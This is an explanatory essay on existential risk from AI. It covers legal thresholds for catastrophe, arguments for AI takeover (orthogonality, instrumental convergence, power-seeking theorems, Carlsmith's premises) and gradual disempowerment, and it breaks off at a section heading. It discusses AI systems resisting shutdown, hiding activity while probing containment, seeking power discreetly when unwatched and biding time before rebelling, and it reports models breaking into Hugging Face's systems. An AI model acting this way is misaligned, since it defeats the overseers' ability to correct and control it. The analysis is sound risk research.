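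Structural causes are the hardest to treat as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents. The Uber crash, for example, involved both bad incentives and bad engineering. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed.

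### Knowing the risk and running it anyway

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that the choice between accident and misuse misdescribes most of the danger. He says "misuse" makes people think of a supervillain, while "accident" sounds like something nobody could have predicted. He expects neither, since he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He told one critic that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He attributes the large majority of existential risk from AI to structural causes and compares it to climate change.

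The law has words for the ground between wanting a harm and being surprised by it. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* sets out five steps:

- Intent: a person wants the harm.
- Oblique intent: they want something else and know that the harm will come with it.
- Recklessness: they know that the harm may come and go ahead.
- Negligence: they should have known that it might come.
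- Accident: nobody could have expected them to know.

The Uber engineers were probably reckless, or at least negligent. By the same standard, a company whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" could hardly call extinction an accident. It might still argue that it was right to take the risk, for instance because less careful rivals would otherwise have taken the lead.

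Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, replied to Krueger that people blame companies for accidents all the time. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" removes blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. He agreed that "accident" implies a lack of blame in situations unrelated to deploying a product. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

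Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the distinction behind the terms "accident" and "misuse". An AI might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Byrnes finds that newcomers assume he means the second case, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. But he agreed that the two terms don't cover everything. For example, two countries might each tell an AI to win a war, and humanity might die in the crossfire. Each AI would have done roughly what its generals wanted, though none of them wanted humanity to die.

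Much of this dispute is about what "accident" suggests to different people. If the word means only that nobody intended the harm, it doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame, and it covers both Krueger's reckless developer and Shah's Boeing example. Even under that definition, Krueger is still right that better engineering won't remove a risk that people have decided to take.

### Safety and security

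Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against failures that nobody is trying to cause, and "security" for protection against an adversary. The difference affects how to estimate the danger. An accidental failure, such as a valve sticking once in ten thousand uses, isn't timed to do harm. But a burglar looks for the weakest window, so a house can be easy to break into even if most of its windows are strong. *Dimensional Characterization* avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies that somebody poses the threat, which isn't true of some risks from AI.

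Loss of control is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem, because the usual distinction assumes that only people can be adversaries. If a misaligned system escapes, no human has attacked anything, so the escape is a safety failure. But if the system hides what it is doing and searches for gaps in its containment, its developers have to defend against it much as they would against a human intruder.

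In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on the risk of an AI system escaping human control with no hostile person involved, although the new name, read literally, would exclude that subject. Later in 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research, and its staff provide the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues, which has a chapter on loss of control. The change of name therefore signalled less interest in everyday social harms and more in crime and national security, but it didn't show whether the government had become more or less worried about extinction.

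### One disaster with four labels

Suppose a developer, racing a rival, puts off an expensive upgrade to its computer security. Thieves copy the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) of its best model. A militant group buys the copy, removes the safeguards and uses the model to design a virus. The group plans to release the virus in a year, but a lab worker catches it before then and exposes other passengers on the bus home.

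All four labels apply. The theft was a security failure, the design of the virus was misuse, and the early release was an accident, though "accident" fits a little loosely because the group's laboratory failed while the AI system worked perfectly. Competition, a structural cause, explains why the upgrade came too late. The disaster would not have happened if any one of the four had been absent, so it would be arbitrary to pick one as the real cause. The labels matter more for choosing a remedy. A security specialist would protect the weights better, and someone concerned with misuse would try to keep weapons knowledge out of the model. Someone who takes the structural view would want rules that make the rival pay for the same upgrade, so that neither company falls behind by being careful.

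The story so far leaves the death toll open. If the virus spreads poorly, it might kill the lab worker and eleven others. If half of humanity catches it and one infected person in fifty dies, it kills 80 million. To cause extinction, it would have to reach every isolated community and leave too few survivors anywhere to sustain a population. The causes are the same in each version, but the death toll depends on the biology of the virus, the quality of the medical response and luck.

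California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, would apply to even the mildest version. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" once it results in a single death or injury. The developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state. If the developer saw an imminent danger to life, it would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

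### What changes when the harm reaches everyone

A disaster that strikes all of humanity seems different in kind from one that strikes a city, though some of the differences are matters of degree. There would be no help from outside, nobody to learn from the mistake or receive compensation, no second attempt, and no record of how often such disasters happen.

Outside help runs out gradually. If a disaster strikes a share *s* of the world's people, then the number of unharmed people for each victim is

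(1 − s) / s

When 1% of people are victims, there are 99 others who could help each of them. At 10% there are nine, at 50% there is one, and at 90% there is one for every nine victims. Most of the potential help is gone well before the share of victims reaches 100%, which is extinction.

Compensation also fails for disasters much smaller than extinction. At $1 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $1 trillion, more than almost any company is worth. One that killed a tenth of humanity would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to be careful only up to the point of bankruptcy, because a larger disaster would cost their shareholders nothing extra.

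Human extinction would leave no one to learn from it. As long as some people survive a disaster, they can find out what went wrong and behave differently, as governments did after the thalidomide scandal and airlines do after crashes. Bostrom therefore concluded in 2002 that trial and error, the way people have learned to handle most dangers, cannot work for this kind of risk.

The lack of a second attempt is also a difference in kind, but it doesn't require everyone to die. People living under a permanent dictatorship, or under AI systems they could no longer remove, might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to fix it.

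A missing record is a common problem with rare disasters. Insurers can price house fires because many houses burn every year. ChatGPT, by contrast, appeared only four years ago. If the chance of a global catastrophe from AI were *p* in each year, the chance of four quiet years in a row would be

(1 − p)⁴

The chance of four years without a catastrophe stays above 5% until the yearly risk, *p*, reaches about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, four such years therefore rule out only yearly risks above about one in two, which is almost no reassurance. They would offer even less if newer systems were more dangerous than older ones. The same calculation applies to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Human extinction differs because nobody would survive to record it, so the record will never show one, however large the risk has been.

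Smaller incidents, such as a stolen model or an escaped agent, can still reveal weaknesses that might contribute to something much worse, provided that somebody reports them. Most official definitions of "catastrophic" harm are meant to help bring weaknesses like these to light, and they set their thresholds for that purpose.

### How low the official thresholds are

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" by both its scale and its causes. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that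 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The statute's preamble mentions "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives loss of control as an example.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a slightly higher threshold for "critical harms", at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill in the New York State Legislature replaced this with California's definition and specified that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. The governor of Illinois signed a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as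 virtually identical to California's and New York's. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that they use the term differently, for risks from the widespread use of AI. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. Its accompanying code of practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization* lists the features that the code uses to select such risks, including a significant impact, speed, a tendency to cascade, and being "difficult or impossible to reverse". The last feature comes close to the permanence that defines an existential catastrophe, but it is a much weaker condition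 because it also covers harm that is difficult but possible to reverse.

Developers also set their own thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI describes this as a high bar. In May 2026, it still called the document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A companion document from the same month, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company follows the new laws. It gives "systemic risk" a third meaning by including risks of severe harm in its definition.

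Converting the thresholds into shares of the world's population shows how far they are from extinction:

| Standard | Deaths (or serious injuries) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois, and New York as amended | More than 50 | 1 in 160 million |
| New York before the amendment | 100 or more | 1 in 80 million |
| EU AI Act | No number | Not defined |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | 1 in 4 million, if "thousands" starts at 2,000 |
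| Catastrophic risk in *Dimensional Characterization* | Several million | About 1 in 2,700, at three million deaths |
| Human extinction | About 8 billion | Everyone |

California's threshold is more than 50 deaths, a toll that a crash between two full coaches could reach. A disaster of that size would have to be about 100 million times larger to kill everyone. One at OpenAI's threshold would have to be about one million to ten million times larger.

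The low thresholds suit what the laws require. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans and report incidents. If developers had to report only threats of extinction, they would file few reports, and probably none about the smaller failures from which people can still learn. The laws also cover extinction, since it would cause more than 50 deaths. But if a company says its new model poses a catastrophic risk, it may mean a chemical attack on a railway station or human extinction, because the legal term covers both.

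Some of the outcomes that people fear most fall outside the definition in California's SB 53, whatever its threshold. The definition requires a single incident, so it would miss a slow transfer of power to AI systems over decades, which might kill nobody. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so if a future president used AI to make an authoritarian government permanent through valid laws, that would not count as a catastrophic risk.

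## Theory: the argument that AI systems could take over

California's SB 53 names a model that evades its developer's control as one cause of catastrophe. People worried about this long before any machine could do it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

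Two more recent writers turned these worries into an argument. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom developed this idea in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he saw the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. The argument is roughly that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, almost any goal would give it reasons to gain power, developers can't reliably choose the goal, and AI may improve too fast for anyone to correct mistakes.

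### Almost any goal, but similar means

In this argument, a goal is any outcome a system reliably works towards, whether or not the system feels anything. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the examples of a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape Earth into a tetrahedron. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. Likewise, a superintelligence might understand that people think killing is wrong without this changing its goals.

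The thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith concedes that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice, and Gallow grants that training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something unrelated, such as tetrahedra. But if the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a machine will be good just because it is intelligent enough.

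Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that whatever a system's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot therefore has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Carlsmith thinks this sets AI apart from other dangerous technology, such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up, because a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it.

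### Why developers might train in the wrong goal

This argument would matter little if developers could simply give a system a harmless goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument as a whole but collects examples of how choosing a goal goes wrong. In one, developers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it according to how high the top of the red brick was, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. In another, the reward matched what developers wanted, which was for a system to open chests with keys, but the system also learned to value the keys. When it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

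Power often helps a system earn reward, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking in training, the obvious remedy, may teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

Thorstad replies that the Lego and key examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands morality, but according to the orthogonality thesis, a model can understand morality without being motivated to act on it. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026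 could presumably have explained why breaking in is wrong.

Thorstad's argument about the degree of misalignment is stronger. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A takeover requires a system that cares so little about human freedom, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's permanent defeat to achieve its goals. Thorstad knows of no example of a goal going wrong that is nearly this extreme.

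### How fast AI might improve itself

Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which better machines design still better ones. Swoboda and colleagues treat it as a step in the takeover argument because it would explain how people lose the ability to correct a flawed system.

A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and first need 12 months to double their own ability. If each doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before, the whole series takes

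12 + 12k + 12k² + … = 12 / (1 − k) months

as long as *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5 the doublings take 12 months, then six, then three, and in principle they would all be over within two years. (Some physical limit would end the series earlier, perhaps far above human ability.) At *k* = 1, ability doubles every year and there is no explosion. At *k* = 1.25, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows down.

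More capable researchers lower *k*, while the obstacles Christiano mentioned, harder discoveries and scarce computing power, raise it. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress, at current rates, into one year. He put the chance of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10–20%. Even at the slower pace, developers would have only a few months to fix problems that they might otherwise have had years to study.

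Carlsmith avoids relying on an intelligence explosion. Slow progress could still end in a takeover if people kept deploying systems they had not learned to align.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Some researchers suspect that such stories merely project human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out whether power-seeking could arise from mathematics alone.

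A small example contains the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off for good. The right branch leads to three end states, and the agent can choose among them. Now give each of the four end states a random reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest, so the best one lies on the right three times in four. An agent that always goes where the reward is highest will therefore avoid shutdown 75% of the time, though nobody gave it any wish to survive. With *n* end states on the right, the share is

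n / (n + 1)

so 99 end states would bring it to 99%.

The theorems don't require the rewards to be random. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the other three end states are worth 3, 2 and 1. An agent with these rewards will choose shutdown. But the four values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to a state other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that in certain environments, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many reshuffles favour the branch with more options as favour the other. They apply this result to a toy world with a shutdown state and two rooms. For that world, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of reshuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters.

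"Power" has a technical meaning here. It is roughly how much reward an agent could get from a given state onwards, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in that state at the start, and E is the average over goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the next step's reward compared with the current step's. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and the state from which the agent can pick any of the three end states has a power of 3/4.

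The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including ones very different from the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their results, which apply only to agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. No real system does this. Counting reshuffles also treats every set of rewards as equally likely, although developers usually try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

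### What survives the objections

Thorstad's main objection is that wanting something doesn't mean being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about avoiding shutdown falls far short of showing that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity.

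He also shows that the same counting argument can give the opposite result. Replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states from which the agent can never return. If the left branch of the fork led to ten different ways of counting sheep, the best end state would lie there 10 times in 13, and most agents would go left. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. But if the number of end states tells us little about what an agent will do unless they differ in ways the agent cares about, the original result loses much of its force too.

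Thorstad then objects to the reshuffling. He thinks well of helping an old lady across the street and very badly of robbing her. If those two values were swapped, he would be a robber, but that doesn't make it luck that he isn't one. His upbringing gave him his values, just as training gives AI systems theirs. He is right that these values aren't assigned at random, but training could still produce power-seeking more often than a random draw would, if seeking power earns reward.

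For the sake of argument, Gallow accepts the premise of random goals and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, however elaborate, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize resources and the other is to garden. But suppose she faces a series of choices, in which she can take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's, with ten prizes in all. She will stop on the first day only if she likes that prize better than the other nine, so she will probably wait. Gallow thus confirms the core claim of the theorems, that an agent with random desires tends to prefer choices that leave it more choices later.

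But a bias towards having more choices can favour dangerous options. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. The bias favours roulette. It is also not obvious that killing everyone would leave her more choices, since other people create many of the decisions an agent faces. Gallow finds two further biases, towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources, improving oneself or surviving.

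The bias towards keeping one's desires could matter a lot, because an agent with it would resist retraining. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Instrumental convergence may therefore be less useful for predicting the behavior of an office assistant than that of a system that could actually take over, which would also be the most dangerous to test.

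### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. His premises concern systems that can plan, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, even if the systems are not superintelligent.

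| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
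| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on it. Using his lowest and highest plausible figures gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the result too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. As a check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his earlier estimates.

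In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much safer in December 2026 than they did in 2021, now that companies sell agents that plan, write software and do research. If both were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would be

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can align such systems and whether people can contain the failures. Carlsmith estimates a more than 10% chance by 2070 of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive. Evan Hubinger also said "more than 10%" in September 2026, but he was referring to the death of everyone within a decade.

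### From losing power to existential catastrophe

If the first five premises hold, people permanently lose power. The sixth premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it a probability of 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. It is still a substantive premise, because it combines a prediction about what AI systems would do with the world and a judgement about what would make the future worth having.

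An AI takeover might not be bad if the AI systems ruled well. Carlsmith doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share the right values, just as he doubts that a chess program that tries to lose would start trying to win if it became more intelligent. AI systems might find cooperation to be in their interest, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that once they are much more powerful than people, who would have little to offer or threaten them with. Less would be lost if the AI systems were conscious and happy, or shared some human values.

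Others would deny the premise on ethical grounds, for instance because they hold a person-affecting view or expect our descendants to suffer. Thorstad also cites Adam Bales's argument that many forms of disempowerment fall well short of existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith is concerned about a loss of power that nobody chose. He allows that people may one day rightly share power with AI systems, especially conscious ones, and he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over them. He wants people to make that decision knowingly, which they can't do after a takeover. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could treat the loss of power described in the fifth premise as the disaster itself. For that person, the total probability of disaster is 5.4%, and the sixth premise hardly matters.

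An argument for extinction risk would need a different sixth premise, that the AI systems would go on to kill everyone. Carlsmith gives no probability for this. He lists extinction as one route to disempowerment, but says that AI systems could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Swoboda and colleagues describe his report as being about disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction. This is an easy mistake to make, but it changes what his 5% refers to.

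Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason to keep the two apart. States seek power, but they don't usually try to wipe out every competitor, partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI system might be similar. If the chance of extinction after disempowerment were 50%, Carlsmith's original figures would imply a 2.7% risk of extinction, and if it were 10%, about 0.5%. (Scenario studies have more to say about whether AI systems in control would kill people.)

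### The claim that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are nearly certain that AI systems would take over. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that an April Fool's post in 2022, ostensibly a joke, had already announced MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity".

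Their claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on when that happens. But it requires much more than the usual takeover argument does:

- Present methods must almost always produce the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems and don't craft them, so nobody can put human values in by hand.
- The superintelligence must be able to defeat everyone, including any other AI systems that people use to watch or fight it.
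- People must be unable to learn enough from weaker systems to get the first superintelligence right, because there will be no second attempt.
- A superintelligence in control must kill people. The authors think that a world of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy strange goals. They reject the suggestions that it might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, or not care enough to kill them.

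For the four together to have a probability of 95%, each would need a probability of nearly 99%, given the ones before it. Carlsmith gives his last four premises a combined probability of about 10%. Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith had in mind systems far less formidable than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also distrusts this way of estimating and has described a "multiple stage fallacy", in which people make a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into steps.

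Much of the criticism concerns the premise that there would be no second attempt. Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that this premise depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book barely defends. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, people can study each generation of AI and correct their mistakes before the next. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump.

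Slow progress helps only if weak systems reveal the flaws of strong ones, and Carlsmith describes how they might not. A misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well for years after deployment because it would lose if it rebelled. So slow progress doesn't remove the worry that AI could take over. The claim that takeover is nearly certain is harder to defend, since people would have years to catch such a system or build better tests. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all of these efforts will almost certainly fail.

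Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. Today's systems learn from human writing, which might bring their values closer to ours, but his conclusion hasn't changed. In her view, the authors use facts about current AI only when those facts help their case.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is more hostile and charges that the argument slips its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If "superintelligence" means a system that can outwit all of humanity at everything, it wins any conflict by definition, and the important question becomes whether anyone can build one.

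Some critics are themselves worried about AI. MacAskill put the existential risk from an AI takeover at 1–10% and favoured many partial measures over a halt to development. Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, objected that critics misstate the book's view, which is that present safety research is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident of that, given that future researchers may have extra time and the help of nearly human-level AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that the book relied on a claim it failed to justify, when weaker claims would have supported most of the same decisions. Bensinger partly agreed. He thought that whether the risk is 20–50% or higher mattered far less than whether governments monitor computing power and prepare for a possible slowdown.

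A weaker claim survives these disputes. If an AI system plans well, has goals that conflict with ours, cares little about the harm it does, and has a realistic chance of winning, then it has a reason to take power. Theory can't establish how often training produces such goals, or whether AI will speed up its own development enough to outpace attempts to correct it. Answering those questions requires experiments on trained models, records of what deployed systems do, and measurements of AI research. Gallow similarly concludes that the dangers of AI, like most dangers, are hard to identify "from the armchair".

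## Theory: the argument that people could lose power without an AI takeover

An AI takeover requires systems whose goals conflict with ours, but people might also lose control of their future without one. Small harms could weaken society until it collapsed. Governments and companies could stop serving people once they no longer needed human workers. Or a few people could use obedient AI to seize power from everyone else.

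### Small harms that end in collapse

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive". In it, a superintelligence causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that AI causes many lesser disruptions, which weaken societies until a further shock brings a collapse they can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

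The lesser disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and unemployment, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said his fears differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the two kinds of concern can't be separated so neatly, and a regulator who limits mass surveillance may also reduce existential risk.

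Her method is systems analysis, the study of how trouble spreads through connected parts. When one power station fails, for example, its neighbours may overload and fail too. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why such systems can have a threshold. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

failures, as long as *R* is below 1. The total is 2 at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. Once *R* reaches 1, the average has no limit. A society could therefore grow more fragile for years with little to show for it, until an ordinary fault did enormous damage.

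Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, and criminals have hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

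Weak institutions would plausibly make such a disaster worse. But the example doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed, because a simultaneous attack on three continents is a major shock that would be terrible for a healthy society too.

The final step, from collapse to permanent collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so trouble in one region quickly spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. The COVID-19 example better supports a weaker version of the hypothesis that Kasirzadeh also mentions, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

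### When institutions no longer need people

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described a way that people could lose power without any collapse, and called it gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, summarises the reasoning in *Gradual disempowerment*. Economies and governments roughly serve human interests, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, people lose one of their main ways of influencing the institutions.

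Companies need people as workers and as customers with wages to spend. If AI did almost every job better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. People would also lose their role in companies' decisions. If a board overruled its AI adviser and the share price plummeted because the AI had the better strategy, other boards would learn not to overrule theirs.

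Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI to do its work would have much less reason to do either. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks that democracy spread because states with educated, free citizens had better armies and more productive economies, and that moral progress contributed little.

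Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children tended to lose out to other groups. If machines did the work, a group could adopt such beliefs and still prosper. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and media companies could use it to make content increasingly addictive.

Changes in one of these areas would make changes in the others harder to reverse. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against regulation, a government that depended on their taxes would have reason to agree, and AI-generated media could persuade voters to accept the result. Nobody would need to plan this, because the first people to hand decisions to AI would benefit and their rivals would then feel they had to follow. For example, a politician might win an election with the help of AI advisers, which would push other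 candidates to use them too.

Others had described parts of this process before. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined AI systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people really want, such as being safe. Andrew Critch's "production web" (2021) is a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and slowly use up the resources people need to live. Kulveit and his co-authors give politics and culture a larger role.

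Disempowerment of this kind might be comfortable for a long time. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become very cheap at first, and thinks people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The danger to their lives comes later, when land or energy runs short. If a family's income rose tenfold while the economy and the price of land both grew a thousandfold, the family could buy ten times as much of anything whose price had stayed the same, but only a hundredth as much land as before. In Duvenaud's scenario, the rest of society comes to think it selfish for a few dozen humans to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

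### A few people with obedient AI

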